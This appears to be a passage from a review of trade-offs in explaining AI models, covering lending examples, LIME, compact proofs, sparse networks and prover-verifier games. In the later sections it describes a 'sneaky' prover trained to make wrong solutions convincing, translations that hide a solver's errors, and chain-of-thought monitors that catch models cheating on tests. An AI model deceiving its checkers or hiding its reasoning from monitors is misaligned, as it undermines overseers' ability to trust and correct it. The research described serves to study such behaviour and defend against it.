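Suzuki and Wang make the weaker assumption that people cannot understand an extremely long explanation. They consider the objection that a long text can be easy to understand if it is regular, such as "01" repeated a million times. They reply that a one-line program could replace any such text, so a short explanation exists too.

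But people can also use a long text with no simple pattern, such as a telephone directory, if they need only a small part of it. A long explanation with a good index might therefore be easy to use, although an auditor looking for a pattern across all the entries would still need a summary.

### Omission as idealisation

If a short explanation of a complex model has to omit something, the omission may be a fault or a reasonable simplification. Cynthia Rudin, who argues for using simpler models, sees it as a serious fault. According to Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, Rudin holds that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong" and that people should stop using such models for high-stakes decisions.

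Sullivan replies that scientists have not usually required their theories to be strictly true. They deliberately introduce distortions, which philosophers call *idealisations*. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that do not attract each other. No real gas is like that, but the law is accurate to well within 1% for air at room temperature and normal pressure. On this view, an explanation is not bad merely because it is false in places, and researchers need a way to tell useful idealisations from deceptive explanations.

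Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses the same idea to answer the objection that after-the-fact explanations are only rationalisations. Fleisher argues that explanations are meant to help people understand, and that people can understand a model well enough from an explanation that does not match it perfectly or work in a similar way. This is plausible for a borrower, but less so for an engineer who wants to change the model, because an explanation like the points system can match every decision and still mislead the engineer.

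Philosophers disagree about whether the false parts of an idealisation contribute to understanding. Some argue that only the true parts have value and that the false parts are just convenient. The lending model fits this view quite well. "We approve people with a steady income and low debt, and nobody else" is useful because the first half is true. The second half is false, and the lender could replace "nobody else" with "a few others" at about the same length. The new sentence is incomplete but sound, and other applicants can learn from it that they may have a chance.

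In many explanations, the true and false parts are hard to separate. If a surrogate model uses a straight line to approximate a curve, its predictions may be slightly wrong almost everywhere. It may be true that a higher income reduces the estimated risk, but the surrogate distorts the size of the reduction. The developer can't remove that distortion by deleting a phrase, but she can report how large the error is and for which applicants it is largest.

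Physicists know that the ideal gas law becomes unreliable at high pressures and near the point where a gas turns into liquid, and they have better equations for those conditions. A borrower who receives a simplified rule usually has no way to find out where it fails. The lender may also benefit from the omission, as in the earlier example, where a bank did not tell a woman that it would have approved her if she had been a man.

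Whether an omission is acceptable also depends on what the reader has to decide. An applicant with a steady income and low debt needs only the two-condition rule and a note that a few others qualify. An auditor has to know who those others are, even if they are only 60 of 10,000 applicants.

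## Why the three cannot be optimised one at a time

Even a short rule can take a huge number of forms, and an analyst looking for one that suits a reader has time to try only some of them. The accuracy she can reach therefore depends on both how long the explanation may be and how much computing she uses to search for it.

### The argument

Suppose the system, the audience and the available methods stay the same. The argument then has four steps:

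- The audience can use explanations only up to a certain length.
- The smallest error an explanation can have depends on the length allowed.
- It takes computing to find an explanation with that error, or to prove that an explanation has it.
- The best achievable value of each property therefore depends on the limits on the other two.

The premise about length is the least precise, because wording and organisation matter too. The premise about error rests on the limits of short explanations, and the one about computing rests on proofs that many explanation tasks are computationally hard.

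Suppose the lender's 30-feature model follows the four-condition rule and ignores everything else. An analyst who doesn't know this wants a short rule that predicts the decisions. She scores a set of features by the best rule that uses only those features, and she can search in two ways. A quick search starts with the best single feature, adds the best companion, and stops when another feature no longer improves the score. A full search scores every set of the allowed size. The table gives the share of applicant types that the resulting rule predicts correctly:

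| | Quick search | Full search |
|---|---|---|
| At most two features | 81% | 81% |
| At most four features | 81% | 100% |

With a limit of four features, the quick search scores only 87 sets. It stops at one of the two pairs, such as steady income and low debt, because no third feature helps. The full search scores all 27,405 sets of four features and finds the whole rule. Neither change helps on its own, so the analyst has to raise the limit from two features to four and switch to the full search to get from 81% to 100%.

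These figures depend on the methods she knows. She could instead take 100 random applicants, switch each of their features in turn, and see whether the decision changes. This takes 3,100 runs of the model, or 31 seconds at 10 milliseconds each, and would almost certainly identify the four features that matter, though it would not prove that the other 26 never do. She could then try the 16 combinations of those four features and write down the full rule.

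The argument therefore implies only that, for a given set of methods, there is a point beyond which improving one property worsens another, not that anyone has reached it. It also matters little for small systems. When the lender's model had only four features, an analyst could check everything in a fraction of a second, so computation did not limit the other two properties.

### Error plus complexity

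Researchers often express the trade-off as a single quantity to minimise. Ribeiro and colleagues did this for LIME. To explain the output for an input x, LIME looks for the surrogate model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the system, and L measures how badly g matches it near x. To estimate L, LIME adds up the squared differences between the outputs of f and g on altered copies of x, using weights πₓ that are larger for copies closer to x. Ω(g) is the complexity of the explanation. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues limit explanations to K words by setting Ω(g) to zero up to that length and to infinity beyond it.

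The formula has no term for computation, but computation still affects the result. Finding the best K words exactly is intractable, so LIME picks them with a faster approximate method and then fits their weights. Using fewer altered copies takes less time but gives a noisier estimate of L. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a model with 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016. Explaining one prediction of Inception, a neural network that classifies images, took about ten minutes.

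Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, use a weighted sum that can include any number of properties:

λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + λ₃L₃ + …

Each L measures how far an explanation falls short on one property, and each λ is a weight that the user chooses. They apply this to feature attributions and consider four properties:

- **Faithfulness:** the attributions match the gradients, which are the rates at which the output changes as each feature changes.
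- **Stability**, which they call robustness: similar inputs receive similar attributions.
- **Smoothness:** similar features, such as neighbouring pixels, receive similar numbers.
- **Simplicity:** the numbers have a small total size, ignoring plus and minus signs.

### A worked case

Suppose a model's gradients for three features of an application are 3, 1 and 0.2. With faithfulness and simplicity as the only properties, the analyst chooses the attributions w₁, w₂ and w₃ that minimise

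(w₁ − 3)² + (w₂ − 1)² + (w₃ − 0.2)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃|)

She can solve this for each feature separately. For a positive w and a gradient g, the slope of the expression is 2(w − g) + λ, which is zero at w = g − λ/2. The best attribution is therefore the gradient reduced by λ/2, or zero if the result would be negative.

| λ | Attributions | Squared error | Squared error if the remaining numbers return to their gradients |
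|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1, 0.2) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (2.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 3 | (1.5, 0, 0) | 3.29 | 1.04 |

A larger λ gives a shorter list and a larger error, as expected. But the last column shows that much of this error is avoidable. The attributions (3, 0, 0) use only one feature, as (1.5, 0, 0) does, but their error is 1.04 instead of 3.29. The formula shrinks the attributions it keeps because it penalises their size rather than how many there are. If we measure intuitiveness only by the number of features listed, (1.5, 0, 0) is therefore off the Pareto frontier.

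LIME avoids this problem by refitting the weights after it picks the words. Tadesse and colleagues prefer to penalise size rather than count features because the optimisation problem is then easier to solve, so their definition of a simple explanation is partly a way to save computation.

The formula also doesn't determine which λ to use. A loan applicant may be better off with λ = 3 and an auditor with λ = 0, but only evidence about their tasks can settle that. Tadesse and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people did better with faithful explanations when auditing a model for compliance, and better with stable ones when predicting what it would do in other cases.

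### Settings that do not trade one property for another

Many explanation methods have a setting that is supposed to trade one property for another. SmoothGrad, for example, averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. Using copies that differ more from the input should make the explanation more stable but less faithful.

Tadesse and colleagues tested this on simple mathematical functions, most of them with three inputs. For a cubic function, using copies that differed more from the input made SmoothGrad less faithful but no more stable. For an exponential function, changing how much the copies differed sometimes made SmoothGrad and LIME explanations both less faithful and less stable. A user who sees faithfulness fall therefore cannot assume that stability has improved.

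Their own method, which minimises the weighted sum directly, found better combinations, partly because the comparison used the same measures that the method minimises. The method also requires computation. If inputs arrive one at a time, it relies on a set of reference inputs, and its explanations get closer to the best possible as that set grows. Some combinations of properties also require a slower kind of optimisation, which Tadesse and colleagues list as a limitation.

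### Linear functions

Tadesse and colleagues remark that no explanation can be best on all four properties unless the function is linear, meaning that its gradients are the same for every input. Linearity alone is not enough. For a points system with the output 3a + b + 0.2c, the attributions (3, 1, 0.2) match the gradients everywhere and never change, so they are perfectly faithful and stable.

They are not perfectly smooth, because the three numbers differ. If the features count as similar, the analyst can make the explanation smooth by giving each feature the average, 1.4, but this raises the squared error from 0 to 4.16. The explanation is also not as simple as possible, because the simplicity measure is best when every number is zero. All four properties can be perfect at once only in the trivial case where the output never changes.

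A linear model removes the conflict between faithfulness and stability but leaves others in place. A lender whose points system has hundreds of unequal weights still has to decide how many to show an applicant.

### Proving that a network works

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how computation, understanding and accuracy depend on each other in networks small enough to check on every possible input. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They used four numbers because longer lists would have taken too long to check in full. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, and the networks were right on 99.92% of them on average.

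The researchers then looked for ways to prove, with less computation, that a network is right at least a certain share of the time. They had studied how the networks worked and found that each one gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. The other parts of the network contribute very little.

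A proof can use this knowledge to skip most of the checking, but it has to assume the worst about everything it skips. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use the knowledge to different degrees. These are four of them, with the average result for the 151 networks:

| Proof strategy | Operations | Certified model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) | 0.9992 |
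| Split the network into three parts and check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 0.953 |
| Also use the attention pattern to check many small numbers together | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 0.702 |
| The same, without one mathematical refinement | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 0.349 |

The networks are equally good in every row, but the accuracy that can be guaranteed differs. Moving from the exhaustive check to the second strategy cuts the computing by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Cutting the computing by a further factor of 16 lowers it by another 25 points. Someone who needs to know that a network is right at least 95% of the time could therefore use the second strategy and avoid nearly all of the computing, but could not make the further 16-fold cut.

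### What understanding contributed

Gross and colleagues measured how much understanding a proof uses by counting the numbers still needed to describe the network fully if the proof's assumptions were right. This count is about a billion for the exhaustive check, 16,000 for the second strategy and 8,000 for the third. In general, proofs that left less unexplained were shorter but gave weaker guarantees.

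If an explanation with fewer details is easier to understand, then intuitiveness and computational cost both improved here while faithfulness got worse. The shorter proofs treat the network as simpler than it is. Some, for example, describe its whole attention pattern by the size of the numbers and ignore the small deviations. However, the researchers did not test whether people found the shorter proofs easier to follow, and they report that the proofs gave no fundamentally new insights into the networks.

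Faithfulness also had an effect of its own. Proofs of the same length tended to give stronger guarantees for those of the 151 networks that the simple description of attention fitted better. In the strategy with the clearest pattern, closeness of fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in the guarantees.

The refinement in the table shows why knowing how a network works can improve a proof so much. Suppose one part of a network adds 10 points to the right answer if the last number is even and nothing if it is odd, while another part does the reverse. The total is always 10. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gives 0, because it treats the last number as odd for one part and even for the other. An analyst who knows that both parts depend mainly on the same number can combine them before taking the worst case, which gives 10. Refinements of this kind raised the certified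 accuracy from 0.349 to 0.702 with about the same amount of computation.

Other worst cases were harder to avoid. The network calculates its attention pattern by multiplying several tables of numbers. The simple description of the final result is very accurate, because that result's main component is about 620 times as strong as the next. But calculating the final result takes many operations, so the researchers also tried simplifying each table before multiplying. Each simplification introduced a small error, and the proof had to assume that these errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. This may be a serious obstacle for larger networks, where errors can build up over many more steps.

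The operation counts also leave out the work of the people who studied the networks and wrote the proofs. Much of that work was specific to single-layer networks and this one task, but the researchers wrote each strategy once and applied it to all 151 networks. They also tested the approach on another 604 networks trained on lists of other lengths. An exhaustive check needs hardly any expert work, so for a single small network it may well take fewer resources overall.

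### Later work on compact proofs

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a strong guarantee and a short proof as goals in tension, and suggests judging an explanation by whether it makes better combinations of the two possible. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies this idea to networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the ways of rearranging five objects. It converts its own explanation and earlier ones into proofs to compare how much of the networks' performance each accounts for. According to a later paper, *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), the result was a stronger guarantee from a more detailed explanation, with a proof of the same length.

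According to the 2026 paper, the main obstacle to using this approach more widely is that someone has to write a proof by hand for each model and task. The paper proposes generating proofs from a crosscoder, which describes a network's activity at several layers with one shared set of features. Once worked out, the general procedure would apply to any network with a crosscoder. So far, it gives a meaningful guarantee for some single layers, but for a whole network the errors are so large that the guarantee rules nothing out.

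### Improving several properties at once

Even if this argument is right, it may not matter much in practice, because many explanation methods are far from the Pareto frontier. There is good evidence for this. The refinement that doubled the certified accuracy needed no more operations, and some settings of SmoothGrad and LIME made explanations worse in two ways at once.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) retrained a sparse autoencoder for the language model GPT-2 so that it would also be accurate when words were replaced with synonyms. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's internal state as a short list of active features. After the retraining, the limit that a verifier could prove on its error fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell by 81%, to about 14. With some extra training, the description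 of GPT-2's internal state became both shorter and more reliable.

In the crosscoder paper, making a crosscoder easier to analyse reduced its accuracy only after a certain point. A crosscoder is easier to analyse if one feature accounts for most of the input to each unit of the network. In a standard crosscoder, the largest feature's average share was 30%. Adding a penalty on the other features during training raised that share to 60% with essentially no loss in how well the crosscoder reproduced the network's activity. Raising it further reduced accuracy, and a share of 92% came with a 25% larger error.

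Better concepts can also make an explanation shorter and more faithful. LIME explains an image classifier by highlighting patches of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photos as "retro", because the tone is not located in any one patch. Highlighting more patches would lengthen the explanation without improving it. An explanation that can use the concept of sepia tone needs only two words. But someone has to think of the concept first, and the reader has to know it.

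Cheaper computing helps when the search for an explanation limits its quality, as it did for the analyst who could only run the quick search. It helps much less with exhaustive checks, because the computation they need grows so quickly with the number of features. It doesn't help a reader who can only take in two conditions. And if developers use the cheaper computing to build larger systems, the cost of explaining them may not fall.

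All three objections are reasons to look for a better method before accepting a loss. They do not refute the argument, because the frontier can move when methods change. But once the analyst has found the full lending rule, no method will reduce it to two conditions without misclassifying some applicants.

### Stability

An explanation can be short, faithful and cheap and still change whenever the lender retrains its model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this is sometimes unavoidable when features carry overlapping information. Their theorem concerns rankings of features by importance and uses three conditions:

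- A ranking is **faithful** to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution for it is larger.
- A ranking is **stable** if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- A ranking is **complete** if it has no ties. This is a much narrower meaning than covering everything that determines the output.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that gives the first feature more importance and another that gives the second more. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property.

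The proof uses the lender whose two records of income, from payslips and bank statements, always agree. One trained model gives the payslips a weight of 2 and the bank statements 0, and another does the reverse. The two models make the same decision about every applicant. A faithful ranking has to put payslips first for one model and bank statements first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. So no ranking without ties can be both stable and faithful to both models.

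More computing can't remove this conflict, because both rankings are already exactly right for their own models. If the two orders are equally likely, any fixed order is wrong for half of the models. In a breast cancer dataset, two closely related measurements of tumour cells swapped places in the ranking 48% of the time across 50 retrained models. Caraker and colleagues also simulated a lender whose data included several correlated kinds of income. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which of 25 equally trained models the lender used.

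Caraker and colleagues, who are independent researchers, checked their main proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The check shows that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but not how often the assumption holds for real models. To find out, they trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features was ranked in the less common order in three or more of the 20 models.

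The paper calls this figure a conservative lower bound because 20 models are too few to detect all unstable pairs. It gives inconsistent detection rates for pairs at the threshold, 32% and about 60%. But the test can also wrongly count pairs as unstable. By the paper's calculation, a pair that is in the less common order only 5% of the time has a 7.5% chance of counting as unstable. If a dataset had 20 such pairs and they were independent, the chance that at least one would count is about 79%. This may partly explain why the rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for larger ones.

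### Ways around the theorem

The lender can accept ties by training many models, averaging their attributions, and reporting two features as equally important when the difference between them is too small to trust. Caraker and colleagues recommend at least 25 models, which takes about 25 times as much computing to train as one model. Even with 25 models, the hardest pair of features in the breast cancer data still changed places about 30% of the time. The lender therefore gains stability but uses more computing and gives less detail. The average also describes what the training procedure tends to produce rather than the particular model that refused an applicant, so an engineer who has to repair that model needs its own attributions.

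Sometimes one feature is clearly more important than another, and no conflict arises. In data from Lending Club, a US lending company, an applicant's age and the length of their credit history were strongly correlated, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions. Age ranked higher in all the retrained models.

Removing one of two overlapping features also works. If the lender deletes the bank statement record, the payslip record has nothing to swap places with. The lender loses no information if the two records always agree, but if they sometimes differ, it does, and the system may be right less often.

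The lender could also remove the randomness from training. Caraker and colleagues switched off random sampling in a popular program for building tree models and got identical rankings in all 50 runs. The rankings became unstable again when they trained on different samples of the data, so removing the randomness helps only until the lender retrains its model on updated records.

In the payslip example, the lender can avoid the conflict by reporting income as a single factor. Its total weight is 2 in both models, so the same explanation is true of both. This explanation is also shorter, and an applicant is unlikely to care which record of her income the model used. An engineer would care which record it used if the bank statements started to arrive late, because only one of the models depends on them.

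## Building systems that are easier to explain

The argument that the three properties constrain each other assumes that the system stays the same. A developer can also change the system to make it easier to explain. This can make explanations shorter and more faithful, but it usually makes the system less accurate, requires more computation or takes more of the experts' time.

### Replacing an opaque model with a simple one

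Rudin (2019) argues for using understandable models in high-stakes decisions. The argument is strongest for tabular data, where each row is a person or an event and each column is a meaningful feature such as income or age. For example, if a lender's neural network has learned the four-condition rule, the lender can replace the network with the rule. The decisions stay the same, and the rule explains all of them exactly.

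Rudin gives the example of predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. Three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use.

Crook and colleagues describe her objections to keeping an opaque model and explaining it afterwards. The explanation can be wrong. A hospital's model might deny someone treatment because of racial bias, while the explanation gives a different reason. Explanations can also be unhelpful. An image classifier's heatmap for "wolf" can look much like its heatmap for "flute", so it gives little reason to believe the animal is a wolf.

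Rudin also doubts that opaque models find useful patterns that simple ones can't use. She thinks opaque models often pick up accidental correlations, and that people who know the data can build any real pattern into a simpler model. Suppose a lender's neural network does better than its points system because it has learned that people who spend more than 40% of their income on rent often default. An analyst who discovers this can add the rent-to-income ratio to the points system, which may then do just as well. Much of the work in this approach is therefore finding such patterns, which takes experts' time.

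Rudin claims that many models can do a task almost equally well, and that one of them is usually simple. The evidence supports only the first part. The retrained models in the study by Caraker and colleagues suggest that a task can have many such models, but they were all of the same type, so they are not evidence that a simple model would have done as well.

Crook and colleagues doubt that a simple model would be good enough for images and language. Almost everyone can recognise a face or follow a sentence, but nobody has managed to write this knowledge down as rules about pixels or word fragments. They also think Rudin is too pessimistic about explaining opaque models. Some saliency methods, such as Grad-CAM, passed the test in which Adebayo and colleagues randomised a classifier's parameters, while others, such as Guided Backpropagation, failed. Passing is weak evidence that a method's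 maps are accurate, because a map that depends on what the classifier has learned could still misrepresent it.

A lender with a few dozen meaningful features should therefore try a simple model first, since it may be as accurate as a complex one, but a company that filters abusive messages probably has no simple model that works well enough on raw text.

### Deciding by comparison with past cases

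Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, tested a compromise for text. They kept a neural network's internal description of each input, which is a long list of numbers, but replaced the final step that turns this description into a decision. In one version, the new step finds the past cases with the most similar descriptions and chooses their most common label. Those cases are the explanation for the decision.

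Suppose a lender's system consults the 15 past borrowers most similar to an applicant and refuses her because 8 of them defaulted. Su and colleagues distinguish three designs, each of which gives up something different:

| | Cases that vote | Cases the applicant sees | What gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case I | All 15 | All 15 | Simplicity |
| Case II | All 15 | 3 | Faithfulness |
| Case III | 3 | The same 3 | Model accuracy |

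They measure simplicity by the number of cases shown, and faithfulness by whether the explanation includes every case that contributed to the decision. Faithfulness in this sense is closer to completeness as defined earlier.

In Case II, the three borrowers nearest to the applicant may all have repaid their loans, which would make the refusal look like a mistake. Su and colleagues suggest instead showing the nearest borrowers whose outcomes match the decision. The applicant would then see three people who defaulted, but would not learn that the vote was 8 to 7. Case III avoids this problem because she sees the whole vote, but with only three votes, one unusual borrower can more easily change the result.

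Su and colleagues tried three kinds of final step on two tasks, detecting toxic statements and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used descriptions from three language models. Overall model accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in 17 of the 18 combinations.

Those averages don't show a larger loss with one of the language models. Replacing the final step with a decision tree reduced the share of toxic statements that the system caught from about 74% to 62%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the tree also raised fewer false alarms and most statements were harmless. The loss would still matter to a company that mainly wants to avoid missing abuse.

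The researchers also searched for training cases whose removal would reverse a decision, to measure how easily someone could contest it. They always found such a set with the voting method, but its median size for toxic statements was 211. Another method grouped the training data into a few clusters and gave each new statement the label of the nearest cluster. Its median set contained 6,377 statements, most of the training data, even though the method sounds simpler.

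These designs make the vote transparent, but not the descriptions that determine who gets a vote. A lender could list the applicant's 15 neighbours without being able to say why the network describes them as similar to her. The explanation is also faithful only to the new system, and Su and colleagues do not claim that it explains the original network, which sometimes gives a different answer. The method would also be hard to use in lending, because a bank can't show an applicant other people's financial records. Su and colleagues did not test the three designs with users, so it is unclear which would help people most.

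### Setting most of a network's weights to zero

A developer who needs a neural network can try to train one whose internal workings are easier to understand. A network's weights are numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the others. In an ordinary, or dense, network, almost all weights are nonzero, so each unit affects many others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI in which most weights are exactly zero, so each unit has only a few connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*).

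The researchers started with a dense network and trained it on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each of the network's weight matrices and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer and fewer weights over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

To test whether this helped, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it well. They fixed every unit outside the circuit at its average activity and adjusted the choice of units until the circuit reached a set level of performance, usually equivalent to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

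A sparse model and a dense model predicted code equally well overall, but the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller for the same performance on a task. Removing only the circuit from the sparse model badly damaged its performance on that task. At least by this test, the circuits were both sufficient and necessary.

### The circuit that closes a quotation

One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this has 12 nodes, which are individual units or the points where information enters or leaves a layer, and 9 connections. It works in two steps:

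- An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- A later attention head, a component that moves information from one place in the text to another, uses the first signal to find the opening mark. It copies the second signal to the end of the text, where its sign determines the closing mark.

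An engineer can follow this explanation and check every part of it. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit uses nine of these, so most of them serve other purposes.

Another circuit determines whether to close one list or two when lists may be nested. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the preceding text, and a high average indicates nesting. If this explanation is right, the model should close too few lists when a list is very long, because the brackets make up a smaller share of the text and lower the average. The full model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Predicting a new error is much better evidence of understanding than matching outputs already seen.

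Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. The work included removing unnecessary nodes that the automatic search had left in and testing their descriptions of the remaining nodes. At that rate, explaining all 20 tasks would take one person about a month, and all of the tasks are far simpler than assessing a loan. The search also took a lot of computing, because the researchers ran it 256 times for each combination of model and task to find good settings.

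### What sparse networks cost

According to Gao and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and to run as dense models of similar ability. A developer trains a model once, but running it requires the extra computing for every output.

A sparse network needs more computing even though most of its weights are zero, because the chips that train and run language models are fastest when they multiply large, solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits built for this can do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The nonzero weights in a sparse network are scattered irregularly, so the chip either processes blocks that are mostly zeros or uses its slower circuits. Training also adds dense calculations, because the change to every weight has to be calculated before the weights to keep can be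 selected.

Better software could make sparse networks more efficient. But Gao and colleagues argue that even on chips designed for them, sparse networks could not match the efficiency of dense ones, because the chips would need extra space for wiring to move each weight individually. They conclude that nobody is likely to build a leading model this way.

Making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions, as expected. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. For example, a larger network might spread the same million connections over ten times as many units, leaving fewer connections to explain for each unit. The extra computation therefore improved both model accuracy and intuitiveness, to the extent that smaller circuits are easier to understand.

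The researchers could not scale this beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing the interpretability they wanted. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes the same limit and high computing requirements.

Small circuits may also be less faithful than they look. Fixing the other units at their averages is a fairly lenient test, because it removes only their variation. A stricter test replaces their activity with values from unrelated text. Gao and colleagues found this test much harder to pass, and acknowledge that their circuits do not fully meet it. The question remained open when *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) cited a forum post titled "Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful".

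Because replacing dense models takes so much computing, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal states at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. This worked less well on a second task. Gao and colleagues suggest training such a sparse model only on a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception, which would take less computing because it would explain less of the dense model.

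### Training a model to write solutions that people can check

A developer can also train a model to write more clearly instead of working on its internals. *Legibility* is how easily a person or a weaker model can check a system's written reasoning. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI studied legibility using school maths problems.

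Researchers first rewarded a language model only for correct final answers. It became very good at solving the problems, but its solutions grew long and eventually became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on. The reward did not measure clarity, so training did nothing to preserve it.

Their alternative uses a much smaller model, the verifier, as a stand-in for a human reader. Each round has two stages:

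- The researchers train the verifier to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.
- They train the larger model, the prover, in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convince it.

The next verifier trains on the sneaky solutions, which makes it harder to fool. The helpful prover then has to write solutions that convince this more careful verifier.

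Kirchner and colleagues describe the goal in terms of completeness and soundness, using both words in unfamiliar senses. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them, and soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution. Neither concerns how the prover reached its answer. A model could guess an answer and then write a valid proof of it, and the solution would be legible without faithfully describing how the model reached the answer.

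Training worked when the verifier used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing. A verifier ten times smaller than that range led to repetitive nonsense, and one as large as the prover led to accurate but hard-to-read solutions. The researchers suspect that a very small model can't check the work, while a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They had not tuned the settings for each size, which may also explain some of the failures.

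### The human test and the legibility tax

In the main human test, 75 people made almost 16,000 judgements of solutions from different stages of training, again with 45 seconds for each. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds. By the end, they could judge its solutions about as well as those from before training, although the prover now solved many more problems.

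Encouragingly, writing for a small model also made the text easier for people to check, even though the training used no human judgements of clarity. However, the researchers left out the roughly one-third of problems on which the sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect. In a separate pilot, the sneaky solutions became harder for people to spot. But only ten people took part, and they saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

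The legible prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60% for the legible prover and 80% for the other model. At these rates, a developer would give up a quarter of the correct answers to get solutions that people can check.

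Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their method overstated this tax because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to convince the reader. A mathematician normally does rough work first and writes a clean proof afterwards. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a second model could similarly rewrite the prover's rough work.

### Separating the solver from the translator

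Kim and Lee tried this with smaller models. They trained one model, the solver, only to get the right answer. They then kept it fixed and trained a second model, the translator, to turn its solutions into a form that a small verifier could check. On 1,024 test problems, the results were:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
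| One model trained to solve and explain together | 22.3% |

The translator therefore removed almost all of the loss in model accuracy. But the comparison with 22.3% probably overstates the benefit. Kim and Lee's joint model could not do rough work before writing its proof, which they acknowledge may have been another main cause of its poor results. It also did much worse relative to the solver than the 2024 legible prover did relative to its own baseline.

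Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it ends with the same answer as the solver's solution, which happened 99.8% of the time. This is a much weaker condition than the usual meaning of faithfulness. Suppose a solver makes two arithmetic errors that cancel out and reaches the right answer, 42. A translation that derives 42 correctly would count as faithful, even though it hides both errors.

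The clean derivation is better than the original for a pupil who wants to know whether 42 is right, but it would mislead an alignment researcher who wants to know how the solver works.

Wrong answers are a problem for both readers. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong. Kim and Lee note that the translator then has the same role as a sneaky one, because it is arguing for an incorrect answer. Readers depend on the verifier to reject such arguments.

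The researchers did not test legibility with people. They report that the translations generally became shorter and better structured, but this does not show that people could check them more accurately. The design also takes more computing than a solver alone, because every problem requires two texts instead of one, and training requires a separate model and several rounds of the game.

### Running a smaller model for longer

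Developers can also use a second model, called a monitor, to check a language model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a property of interest in a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated on a coding test.

Monitorability is related to faithfulness but less demanding. The reasoning can leave out most of what happened inside the model as long as it contains enough for the monitor to detect the property it is looking for. Monitorability also depends on the reader. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) gives the example of a faithful text in French, which is useless to a monitor that can't read French.

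The monitorability score is the rate at which a monitor flags cases that have a given property, multiplied by the rate at which it clears cases that don't. If a monitor flags 80% of the cheating and clears 95% of the honest work, the score is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores 0.

The researchers used 24 test environments, some of which resemble the hint tests of written reasoning. Monitors given only the reasoning did much better than monitors given only the model's actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

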